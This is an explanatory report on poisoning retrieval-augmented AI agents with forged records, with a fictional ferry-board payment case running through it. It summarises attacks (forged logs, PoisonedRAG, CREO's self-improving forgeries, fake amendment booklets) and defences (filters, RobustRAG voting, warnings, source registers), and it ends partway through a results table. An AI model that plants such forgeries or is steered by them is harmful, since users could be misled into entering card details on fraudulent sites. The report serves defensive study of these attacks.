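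The experiment that most resembles a forged record involves the card game *6 Nimmt!*. On his personal website, Stoner describes inventing a world championship for the game and claiming to have won it. He supported the claim with a press release on a $12 domain and a paragraph added to the game's Wikipedia article, and several leading models later repeated the claim. Though not a working paper, the press release announced an official result that no organisation had recorded. Stoner chose the game partly because, as far as he knew, it had no real world championship to contradict his claim. He estimated that a search for the champion would return only about ten meaningful sources.

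## When an archived FAQ, an implementation log and a current page disagree

Stoner chose a championship that no genuine page could contradict. A forger writing about a working institution seldom has that advantage, because the institution publishes its own pages. But genuine pages also contradict one another, often because somebody updated one and forgot another, so a conflict between a forged record and a genuine page can look like an ordinary inconsistency.

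### A ferry board and its payment provider

The Westmere Ferry Board is fictional, and so are the payment companies Alderpay and Birchpay. A passenger asks a retrieval agent which company handles card payments for the board's season tickets. The agent finds three texts:

- **An archived FAQ**, which a web archive captured in March 2024. It names Alderpay.
- **An implementation log**, which lists completed technical work. An entry dated 2 September 2025 records that card payments moved from Alderpay to Birchpay the day before.
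- **The current payments page**, which explains how to pay by card but names no provider. The footer gives January 2026 as the last update.

Read in date order, these texts suggest a switch, so an agent would probably answer "Birchpay". In a harder version, the current page still names Alderpay, and the agent has to decide whether the log is wrong or the page is out of date.

### Four dates

Alderpay handled the payments for some period, which is when the fact held. Somebody wrote each page on one date and last edited it on another. Finally, an archive or the agent's own software saved the copy that the agent reads. The agent knows few of these dates:

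| | Archived FAQ | Implementation log | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fact held | Not given | From 1 September 2025, if the entry is true | No provider named |
| When somebody wrote the page | Unknown, possibly years before 2024 | 2 September 2025, if the entry is true | Unknown |
| When somebody last edited it | Unknown, but before the capture | Unknown | January 2026, according to the footer |
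| When the copy dates from | March 2024 | Unknown unless the search tool reports it | Unknown unless the search tool reports it |

An edit date applies to a whole page, so it is weak evidence that any one sentence is current. The board's web editor may have changed a fare in January and left a paragraph about payments as a colleague wrote it in 2021. If that paragraph names Alderpay, the recent date in the footer makes the information look better confirmed than it is.

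The opposite mistake is to treat an old publication date as proof that the text is old. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google searches limited to pages from before a cutoff date, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one returned page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55% of 389 questions. The causes included later edits, unreliable date metadata and panels of related content. An agent that searches for pages from before September 2025 may therefore receive text written after the supposed switch.

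Some edits leave no trace on the page. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes how the New York Times replaced a passage in an article without a notice and kept the original publication date. Earlier captures in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages, revealed the change.

### Two histories behind the same texts

Suppose the records are genuine. The board awards Birchpay a contract in June 2025 and switches to it on 1 September. The board's IT contractor records the work in a log on the contractor's own project site. The old FAQ disappears when the board redesigns its website. In January, the web editor updates the fares and deletes the provider's name from the payments page, because passengers see it at the checkout anyway.

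In a scenario where the log is forged, the board never leaves Alderpay. The FAQ disappears in the same redesign, and the editor makes the same changes in January. In February, an attacker builds a site that looks like a contractor's and publishes a log there with an entry backdated to September. The attacker might want passengers to trust a fake Birchpay payment page.

The agent receives the same words in both cases. A more careful reading can't tell the two histories apart, and neither can a more capable model that has only these three texts. The agent needs evidence from elsewhere:

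| Outside evidence | If the switch happened | If the log is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout on the board's own site | Shows Birchpay | Shows Alderpay |
| A link from the board's site to the log | Plausible | None, unless the attacker can edit the board's site |
| A public notice of the contract award | Likely for a large contract | None for Birchpay |
| An archived capture of the log from autumn 2025 | Possible | None, because the log didn't exist yet |
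| A reply from the board, through contact details found independently | Confirms the switch | Denies it |

The checkout is the best evidence because it shows which company takes the money now. It would also settle the harder case, in which the current page still names Alderpay. A missing link, notice or capture proves much less, because archives don't save every page and a change made by amending an existing contract may never appear in a public register. A capture from autumn 2025 would rule out a forgery first published in February, but an attacker could have planted the log in September.

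### Old copies of the current page

An agent that opens the current page may receive an old copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long AI search services keep such copies. They built two websites with a unique code in each page and changed some pages between questions. They then used the server logs to see which answers followed a new download.

They also asked each service about public counters, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. These numbers only rise, so the number in an answer shows how old the copy was.

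| Service | Time until answers reflected a change on the test sites | Typical delay on public counters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
| xAI | A day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | A day or more | About 11 hours |
| Google | Not measured | Close to zero |

Website owners have little control over how long AI systems reuse a saved copy of a page. A site can set a limit with a setting called Cache-Control, but OpenAI and xAI ignored every version that Chen and colleagues tried. Anthropic began obeying the strictest version on the test sites in mid-October 2026, though it still used a copy more than ten days old to answer a question about one public counter with that setting.

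OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another's question. If a web host took down the forged Westmere log, a stored copy might go on misleading other passengers for a day or longer. Chen and colleagues didn't test deleted pages, but they found that Anthropic's service still reported a page as broken up to about 11 hours after its owner had repaired it. If this happened to the current page, an agent might have only the FAQ and the log to go on.

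In about 60% of follow-up questions, OpenAI's service downloaded the changed page but still answered from the old version. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the download to update that copy for the next question, but they couldn't see inside the service to check.

To find out whether this happens on established sites, the researchers tested about 90 popular homepages that change often. They first asked the service a question about each page, which gave it a chance to store a copy. Twenty minutes later, they asked it to quote a changing part of the page at its normal address. As a control, they asked about the same page at the same time using an address with a random tag, which forced a new download. They called the normal answer stale only if it didn't match the live page and the control answer did.

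Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, compared with 3 cases in which only the control answer was wrong, so chance errors are unlikely to explain the difference. According to the fetch times its tool reports, 65% of the page copies were more than an hour old and 7% were more than a week old. The counts for the other services were inconclusive: 12 stale answers against 4 control-only errors for xAI, 17 against 13 for Google, and 10 against 9 for OpenAI.

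The 20 stale answers are not a reliable estimate of how often the problem occurs. For 44 of the 90 pages, neither of the Anthropic answers matched, often because the service couldn't read the page or quoted the wrong part. A ferry board's payments page also changes far less often than a news site's homepage, so an old copy is usually still correct. The risk mostly arises in the days after a change, when a genuine log is most likely to contradict a stored copy.

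Some apparent gaps in a page come from the way agents read it. None of the three services tested on the controlled sites could read text that a page adds with JavaScript, which many sites use to load payment forms. The Westmere page could therefore show Birchpay's name to every passenger while the agent found no provider named. xAI's service also read only the first half megabyte of a long page, so it could miss the relevant entry in a long log that puts its newest entries at the bottom.

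### What an archive's timestamp proves

The FAQ's capture date appears more trustworthy than the other dates because it comes from a third party, but it may not apply to everything on the page. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) explains that an archive saves a page's main file separately from its images and other parts, combines them when somebody opens the page, and labels the whole page with the main file's capture time. The study found many pages whose parts were captured more than a year apart, and a few with gaps of over ten years.

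If the FAQ names Alderpay in its main text, the timestamp shows that the archive received those words from that address in March 2024. If the name appears only in a logo, the image could date from another year. Either way, the archived copy doesn't show when the FAQ was written or whether Alderpay was still the provider in March 2024, because the page may already have been out of date.

Several captures of a page can show roughly when it changed. *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (2023) describes how reporters used the Wayback Machine to investigate the campaign of Blake Masters, a US Senate candidate, which had removed references to his earlier statements on abortion and the 2020 election from his website. If captures of Westmere's payments page named Alderpay in August 2025 but not in October, they would fit the log, but they wouldn't show that Birchpay took over.

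A reader also has to recognise an archived page as old. The project page for Lerner, Kohno and Roesner's *Rewriting History* has a notice at the top saying that it is unmaintained and may be out of date. A similar notice on the FAQ would help an agent only if the retrieval software kept it. Wan and colleagues' pipeline, for example, kept only the best-matching passage, so it could easily lose a notice at the top of a long page.

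### When the archive itself is wrong

This assumes the archive preserved the page faithfully. In a talk quoted on DSHR's Blog (2020), web-archiving researcher Michael Nelson argues that people have so fully accepted archives as a neutral authority on the web's history that they are unprepared for one that is mistaken or malicious.

Lerner and colleagues showed how an outside attacker might change what an archived page displays after its capture. The University of Washington Security Lab (2017) describes one demonstration in which a 2011 capture temporarily displayed content from 2017.

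A website's owner can also deceive the archive at the time of capture. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025) describes publishers who recognise an archive's crawler, the program that collects pages, and control what it saves. *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'*, listed as a 2026 Elbsides talk, describes publishers who hide from archives or selectively deceive them. These tactics threaten the Westmere log more than the FAQ, because the attacker in the forged history controls the log's site and could show the archive a harmless page while giving agents the false entry.

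An archive's operator has the most direct control over its captures. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today and to remove the roughly 695,000 links to it. They had seen evidence that the archive had altered its own captures, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. The archive's operator was in a dispute with the blogger Jani Patokallio, and editors had already accused the site of using visitors' computers to attack his blog.

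Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* (2026) reports that the altered captures were of another person's blog post that Patokallio had mentioned. The change apparently replaced an alias used by the operator with Patokallio's name. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the evidence points to an attempt to discredit him. An equally small edit could replace Alderpay's name in the Westmere FAQ, and an agent reading only that capture could not detect the change.

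Archivists say a file has fixity if it has not changed since it was captured. A common test is to calculate its hash, a short fingerprint, and compare it with an earlier one. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing these fingerprints on the web and storing copies in several archives, so that no single operator could change both a page and every record of its fingerprint.

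However, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested hash comparison on public archives and found it unsuitable for verifying that archived pages are unchanged (*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*). One likely reason is that an archive reassembles each page when somebody opens it, so a missing image or a changed banner can alter the hash and cause another false alarm even when the text is untouched.

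Comparing captures from separately run archives is probably more practical for an agent. This would expose an edit made by one archive's operator, but not a false page that the publisher had shown to every archive. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic records of where web content came from, but the design is untested.

### When the agent has both the old fact and the new one

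Even if the log is genuine and the agent has retrieved it, the agent may still answer Alderpay. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. In one example, an early statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one named Thomas Kyd instead, so Kyd was the right answer within the test.

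For each of 74 questions, the models saw four statements. In one condition, these were the newest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

| Model | Correct without the obsolete fact | Correct with the obsolete fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Every new wrong answer was the obsolete one. In a separate test on 100 questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% with about four retrieved statements to 32% with about 34, although the newest fact was always among them.

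The obsolete facts in this test were often true in the real world, so the models may have chosen them because they matched their training data, not because they were older. That would matter less for Westmere, since few models will have learned which company processes a small ferry board's payments. Both models are also fairly small, and the larger one did much better. Retrieving a correction and using it are still separate steps in the Westmere case, and a system can fail at either.

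A model that prefers old facts would have some accidental protection against a forged log, but it would also ignore genuine ones. However, models of similar size often accepted the forged updates in ToxicRAG over the old answer. Those updates explained why the answer had changed, whereas Poikarayil and colleagues' statements gave only the new value. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but they raise the possibility that a model would trust the old FAQ over a terse honest log, yet abandon it for a forged log that explains the change convincingly.

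The current Westmere page poses another problem because it drops Alderpay's name without announcing a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice changes that nobody states directly. In one example, a user who enjoys cycling to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best model handled 55.2% of 1,200 questions correctly. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation. A passenger who asked how to get a refund from Alderpay after the switch would be making the same kind of assumption. The tests used personal conversations, so they show only that the general skill is weak.

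### Answers that ignore the conflict

An agent can also give one provider's name without mentioning that the texts disagree. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* includes an audit of 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed the service's own correctness check, yet 32 did not address a conflict in the retrieved pages, and 85 relied on cited pages that shared an origin.

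The audit stopped at the first fault it found in each answer. An answer that cited sources with a shared origin was never checked for conflicts, so the 32 are probably an undercount. The audit also covered only one company's assistant, and the paper doesn't claim that other services fail at the same rate.

To pass the remaining checks, an answer must acknowledge the disagreement, attribute each version to its source, and weigh the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B using their judge model's scores, the share of its answers that passed the test for spotting conflicts rose from 19% to 40%.

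A good answer about Westmere would report that the archived FAQ names Alderpay, that a log dated September 2025 records a move to Birchpay, and that the current page names neither. It might then favour the log as the most recent explicit evidence. The judge model should give that answer the same score whether the history is honest or forged, because it assesses how well an answer uses its sources, not whether they are true. The score would be low either way, since the test requires at least two independent sources for a main claim and only the log names Birchpay. The passenger would still learn that the Birchpay claim rests on the log, and could check who published it.

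### How many alarms would be right

A screening tool could try to flag forged logs automatically. Suppose it examines 1,000 conflicts like the one at Westmere, and 20 of them involve a forgery. It catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 30% of the 980 honest conflicts. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that a flagged case is a forgery is

$$P(\text{forged}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.9\times 20}{0.9\times 20+0.3\times 980}=\frac{18}{18+294}\approx 6\%$$

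So the tool raises 312 alarms, and about 94% of them are wrong. The result depends heavily on how common forgery is and how often the tool flags honest cases:

| Forgeries per 1,000 conflicts | Forgeries caught | Honest conflicts flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 18 | 294 | 6% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
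| 200 | 90% | 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% |

The first row shows the performance that the Westmere example implies for a tool that reads only the three texts. The texts are identical whether the log is honest or forged, so the tool must flag the honest log as often as the forged one, and its alarms are no evidence of forgery. A tool can do better only by using outside evidence or a forger's mistakes.

Nobody knows what share of these conflicts come from forgery. It could be well below 2%, because stored copies, unmarked archive pages and forgotten updates also cause conflicts.

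Even the tool with a 30% false-alarm rate has some value, because only 2 of the 688 conflicts it leaves unflagged involve a forgery. An agent that rejected all 312 flagged logs and used the FAQ instead would stop 18 deceptions, but it could give passengers outdated information in as many as 294 honest cases. Checking the board's checkout before answering would avoid most of both errors, but it would take 312 extra checks to find 18 forgeries. That is probably justified when a passenger is about to enter card details, and harder to justify when somebody is only curious about the provider's name.

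## Screening by content: filters, aggregation and warnings

Content screening judges a page by its text, regardless of who published it. An agent can search the text for suspicious words, measure how natural the writing is, compare answers drawn from different pages, or read with a description of known attacks in its instructions. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested all four against forged documents that a language model had improved over several rounds. Only the descriptions of known attacks helped much, and they helped one model far more than another.

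### Keyword filters

A keyword filter rejects text containing words or patterns that its designer associates with attacks. It depends on planted pages containing something that genuine pages lack. Some do, since hidden commands often use stock phrases, and PoisonedRAG's texts include a copy of the user's question, which few genuine pages would.

An attacker who knows which features a filter looks for can usually leave them out. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage defence that begins by scoring each document's wording and simple statistics. It cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copied question from each planted text and added a plausible title, leaving the false passage unchanged. All 500 texts they tested passed the first stage. On Natural Questions, the revised attack succeeded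 62% of the time against the full defence and 56% with no defence.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The filter rejects texts above a threshold, on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally.

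That assumption holds for attacks that use optimised strings of near-gibberish. Chen and colleagues measured a median log-perplexity of almost 5 for one such attack in their tests of MIRAGE. Their own fluent forgeries scored about 1, the same as genuine documents.

Researchers usually summarise a filter's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen planted text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table combines results for PoisonedRAG, which Mohanty and colleagues cite, with those in *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on automated fact-checking, and *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026).

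| Attack | Test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 0.25 |
| PoisonedRAG | MS-MARCO | 0.12 |
| ADMIT | Fact-checking claims | 0.23 |
| DEJA, from *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | Natural Questions | 0.55 |
| DEJA, from *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | HotpotQA | 0.76 |

A score well below 0.5 means the planted texts were usually more predictable than the genuine ones. In the ADMIT test, the filter flagged over 60% of genuine passages and missed over 80% of planted ones.

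Reversing the filter to reject unusually smooth text would catch more of these attacks. DEJA's documents also read more fluently than genuine financial texts, but *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that a reversed filter would penalise the most reliable financial passages. It would probably also penalise genuine committee minutes, which follow set formulas.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found that measuring the perplexity of a whole text was ineffective. It proposes splitting each text in two and comparing the parts, because planted texts often vary more between parts. This might reveal a clumsy sentence added to somebody else's page, but it would be less useful against a document that one model wrote in its entirety.

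### What the filters find in a fluent memo

The attacker who forged the Westmere log could also publish a staff memo that gives the date of the supposed switch to Birchpay, names the team responsible and explains where to send questions about refunds. A keyword filter would find no command and no copied question in it. Adding words such as "approved" and "replaces" to the filter's list would catch this memo, but also a large share of genuine memos about suppliers.

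The false statement barely affects perplexity. Suppose the memo has 200 tokens, and the model gives 199 of them a probability of 1 in 10. The name "Birchpay" is so unexpected that it gets only 1 in 10,000. The perplexity is then

$$10^{(199+4)/200}\approx 10.4$$

compared with 10 if the name had been as predictable as everything else. A real memo announcing the same switch would contain the same surprising name, so its score would be much the same.

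A language model does no better as the filter. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to classify documents as genuine or planted, it mistook MIRAGE's forgeries for safe documents. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks in their poisoning benchmark and found that methods for detecting planted text did little against most attacks. Combining detection with changes to the prompt or system worked better, but gave only partial protection.

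### RobustRAG: answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, the defence Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, doesn't try to recognise planted text. It limits how much any single page can influence the answer:

1. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. The software extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one.
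3. It discards keywords with low counts.
4. The model answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, without the passages.

Another version combines the model's predictions for each successive token instead of counting keywords.

A planted page can add only one to a keyword's count, however persuasive it is. In a simple vote, the attacker therefore can't change the result if the honest passages put one answer ahead by more votes than there are planted passages. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, whatever the planted passage contained.

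Real attacks under the same conditions succeeded at most 15% of the time with RobustRAG, compared with 37% to 100% without it. The models were small and are now old, and the defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber planted ones. It disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted.

### When counting gives the wrong answer

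How many pages cover a subject matters as much as how many are false. For short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword if its count is at least

$$\mu=\min(0.2n,\ 3)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer. Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages about Westmere's payment provider, and each answer names one company:

| Passages that give an answer | $n$ | $\mu$ | Names kept | Correct answer |
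|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older pages say Alderpay, a forged log says Birchpay | 9 | 1.8 | Alderpay | Alderpay |
| Eight older pages say Alderpay, a genuine log says Birchpay | 9 | 1.8 | Alderpay | Birchpay |
| One old FAQ says Alderpay, a forged log says Birchpay | 2 | 0.4 | Both | Alderpay |
| One old FAQ says Alderpay, three planted pages say Birchpay | 4 | 0.8 | Both | Alderpay |

RobustRAG blocks the lone forgery in the top row, but it also blocks the genuine correction below it, because a true record of a recent change looks like an outlier until other pages are updated.

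The threshold offers little protection on an obscure subject, because a single planted page's answer passes whenever five or fewer passages contain an answer. The model must then choose between two company names without dates or sources. In the bottom row, a plain majority vote would choose Birchpay. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a later defence for web search, also assumes that honest retrieved documents are relevant to the question and acknowledges that this may not hold.

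An attacker can also target the count directly. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, 2026) describes spreading a false claim across several documents that each look plausible and reinforce one another. With ten passages, RobustRAG's threshold never exceeds two, so two planted pages with the same answer always pass it.

Newer tests of the same approach show smaller benefits than the original tests. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), answering from each passage separately and taking a majority vote reduced attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. Adding changes to the search stage lowered the rate to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a defence modelled on RobustRAG against an attack that plants one document per question. The attack still succeeded on 43% of Natural Questions items, 39% of HotpotQA items and 20% of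 MS-MARCO items. The test didn't measure how many correct answers the defence would lose without an attack.

A vote among several models cannot replace separating the documents. TriShieldRAG's last stage gives the same question and the same passages to models from three companies. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. Even when planted texts were a minority, the whole defence let through 13% of attacks when one text in five was planted and 42% when two in five were.

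### CREO: forgeries that improve over rounds

The attacks above are fixed, so a defender could study them and prepare. To test an attacker who adapts, Wang and colleagues developed Contrastive Rollout Evolutionary Optimization (CREO), which maintains a pool of up to ten strategies for writing forged documents. In each round, a language model compares successful and failed attacks and revises the strategies. New versions that do better replace similar older ones.

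The agents searched a collection of 197 million web documents. For each question, the attacker wrote a page of 100 to 300 words, and software added it to the search results if it ranked highly enough. Wang and colleagues tested five models on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They compared CREO with AuthChain, which adds an institution's endorsement to a chain of evidence, and FactSwap, which replaces the answer in a genuine document.

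A judge model checked for two kinds of harm. In *adoption*, the agent uses the forged page as evidence, even if its final answer is right. In *refusal caused by contradiction*, the agent declines to answer because the forged page conflicts with another document. Two people and two other models each agreed with at least 96 of the judge's labels in a sample of 100.

The defence was a warning in the agent's instructions. It described the attacker's known strategies and the questions on which those strategies had worked, with directions to treat matching documents sceptically and check them against others. The agent faced the new attacks with no warning in the first round and with the previous round's warning in later rounds. Each round ended with a test using an updated warning.

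Across the three rounds, the combined rate of adoption and refusal averaged 64.2% to 74.6% before the update and 60.5% to 64.9% after it. The table lists the two rates separately, averaged from the results for each model and question set.

| Attack | Warning | Adoption | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | None | 9% | 12% | 20.9% |
| FactSwap | Updated | 8% | 10% | 18.1% |
| AuthChain | None | 51% | 5% | 55.7% |
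| AuthChain | Updated | 24% | 14% | 37.5% |
| CREO, round 1 | None | 27% | 48% | 74.6% |
| CREO, round 1 | Updated | 17% | 44% | 61.8% |
| CREO, round 3 | Previous round's | 16% | 49% | 65.2% |
| CREO, round 3 | Updated | 17% | 48% | 64.9% |

CREO had the highest total, but most of its effect came from refusals. Without a warning, agents adopted AuthChain's forgeries almost twice as often as CREO's.

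### Why the agents refused so often

Much of this happened because Wang and colleagues told the agents to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted one another on a key fact, and not to judge which document was more credible. An agent that followed these instructions had to refuse whenever a forgery contradicted a true page in this way, however weak the forgery was.

The agents were also not allowed to use knowledge from their training. Qwen3-Max could answer 74% of the HotpotQA questions without searching, so this rule often deprived it of a good reason to reject the false page. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking mode, although thinking might have helped them resolve conflicts. An agent without these restrictions would probably refuse less often, though it might replace some of those refusals with false answers instead of correct ones.

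An agent that refuses to answer usually does less harm than one that accepts a forged claim. A passenger who learns that two pages disagree about Westmere's payment provider can ask the ferry board, but one who gets a confident false answer may enter card details on the wrong site. A refusal could still serve an attacker who wants to bury a true record.

Other parts of the design favoured the attacker. The model writing the forgery had the true answer, so it could contradict that answer. Someone inventing a hospital's private purchasing decision might not know what the hospital had decided. The software also added the user's question to the forged page when calculating the page's vector, which helped the page rank higher.

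The evidence that revision made the forgeries more convincing is modest. When Wang and colleagues kept the warning fixed, accuracy was lower in round 3 than in round 1 in every case they tested, falling from 25% to 15% for Qwen3-Max on HotpotQA, for example. Without a warning, accuracy fell only from 20% to 18% for Qwen3-Max and from 30% to 28% for GLM-5.1. The revisions may therefore have done more to evade known warnings than to make the pages more believable in general.

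One of CREO's final ten strategies, which appeared in the third round, imitates an entry in an official registry or database. It is the closest of the ten to a forged record. CREO discards any strategy that never works on a set of 20 trial questions, so this one must have succeeded at least once. But CREO doesn't report results for each strategy or compare the registry format with the same claim in plainer prose, so it provides little evidence about whether institutional style helps.

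### How the defences compared

Wang and colleagues compared the defences on 100 HotpotQA questions. Keyword and perplexity filters barely changed the combined rate of adoption and refusal, while RobustRAG reduced it moderately. HotpotQA may be a poor fit for RobustRAG, because a model that reads each page separately will often lack one of the facts it needs.

For warnings, the paper reports a "substantial interference reduction" and gives figures of 53% for Qwen-Turbo and 17% for GLM-5.1. These look like the sizes of the reductions, but they are almost certainly the rates that remained. The main results for the same question set make this clear:

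| Model | No warning, round 1 | Updated warning, rounds 1–3 | Figure given for warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 71% | 54–60% | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 14–19% | 17% |

If the figures are the rates of interference that remained after warnings, the warnings removed about a quarter of the interference for Qwen-Turbo and three quarters for GLM-5.1. If 17% were instead the size of GLM-5.1's reduction, more than half of the attacks would still have affected it, which contradicts the main results.

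### Warnings against AuthChain

Warnings worked better against AuthChain, whose method doesn't change. On MuSiQue, the results varied considerably with the model. Answers that relied on the forgery don't count as "correct".

| Model | Adoption, without → with warning | Refusal, without → with warning | Correct, without → with warning | Correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 61% → 45% | 4% → 15% | 30% → 32% | 81% |
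| Qwen3-Max | 65% → 30% | 7% → 15% | 28% → 51% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% → 27% | 10% → 31% | 44% → 41% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 41% → 19% | 4% → 17% | 42% → 47% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% → 6% | 7% → 2% | 41% → 81% | 82% |

With the warning, GLM-5.1 was almost as accurate as it had been without an attack, and its adoption rate fell to 5% on HotpotQA and 6% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Warning a capable model that attackers forge institutional endorsements can evidently remove most of the endorsements' effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 also adopted fewer forgeries, but it refused so much more often that it gave slightly fewer correct answers.

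Some of GLM-5.1's improvement may not have come from the description of the attack. The warning also included an instruction to be sceptical of suspicious documents, which relaxed the rule against judging credibility. An agent given only general permission to weigh its sources might have recovered some of the same accuracy, but Wang and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

General advice has helped less in other studies. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable website to the search results in 300 test cases and found that reminders about unreliable sources gave limited protection. In HAE-GEO, many endorsements of invented brands also remained despite verification prompts. A specific description may work better because it gives the model a pattern to recognise, but the studies' tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

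The specific warning also depended on information a real defender would rarely have, because Wang and colleagues built it from the attacker's own list of strategies. Even so, the first updated warning reduced CREO's average total only from 74.6% to 61.8%. A defender working from past incidents would know less and would always be behind an attacker who kept changing methods.

The study also did not measure whether warnings make answers worse when every document is genuine. GLM-5.1's high accuracy suggests that it could still use genuine pages while rejecting AuthChain's, but the test questions rarely depended on an institution's internal records. If a committee's minutes are the only true source for an answer, a warning about forged official documents could lead the agent to reject them.

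## Screening by source: registers, trust labels and ranking

A forged minute and a genuine one can have the same wording, so source screening relies on information from outside the text, such as who published a document and how it arrived. A source register admits only listed documents or publishers, while a trust label lets everything in but ranks some of it lower. Two experiments from 2026 tested these methods on private collections, where screening is easier than on the open web because the operator controls what goes in.

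### A poisoned library of building regulations

The register test comes from Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), which describes an attack on a system that answers questions about the UK's building regulations. The system's software, LightRAG, splits documents into passages, as most RAG systems do. LightRAG also uses a language model to extract entities, such as an escape stair, and the relations between them, and to write a short description of each. It stores these in a graph, and the answering model receives both the passages and the descriptions.

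The collection contained two official volumes, split into 850 passages. The 150 test questions mostly asked for values such as the minimum width of a stair. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and wasn't a refusal. The main attacks were:

- **Text attack.** As in PoisonedRAG, each planted text joined a copy of the question to a false passage, here formatted like a regulation. With five texts per question, it succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%).
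- **Graph attack.** Each planted text took an entity that appears in two parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and made a false claim about which rule applies to it. With five texts per question, it succeeded on 22 questions (15%).
- **Amendment attack.** A fabricated 2026 "amendment booklet" changed one value. This was a small study of three cases.

The amendment booklet is very close to a forged record because it reports an official change that nobody made. All 18 answers in the three cases gave the false value as the current rule. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, attributed it to the 2019 edition, and added that the 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The scoring counted none of the 18 as a successful attack because the correct value still appeared, and it marked many correct. Attack success rates can therefore miss the main effect of a false update,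 which is to make the true answer look outdated.

The thesis doesn't compare the booklet with plain prose stating the same false value. The passages in the text attack also looked like regulations, so these results don't show whether official style helped.

### The register and two other layers

The register lists each approved file with its hash, or fingerprint. When a user asks a question, the first layer gives each passage 2 points if its file is on the register with a matching hash, and −1 otherwise. These points count towards the passage's ranking, along with its similarity to the question and a penalty for unusual text. Unlisted passages ranked below the 20 passages that the model could read.

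The second layer compares numbers in the graph's relations with a table of 145 correct values and deletes relations that contradict it. The third uses a small language model to check each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cites. If the evidence doesn't support the sentence, the system withholds the answer.

He tested every combination on a collection containing the graph attack, using 72 questions that the attack targeted and 78 that it did not. A refusal counts as wrong in the accuracy figures.

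| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Refused, attacked questions | Correct, attacked questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Register | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
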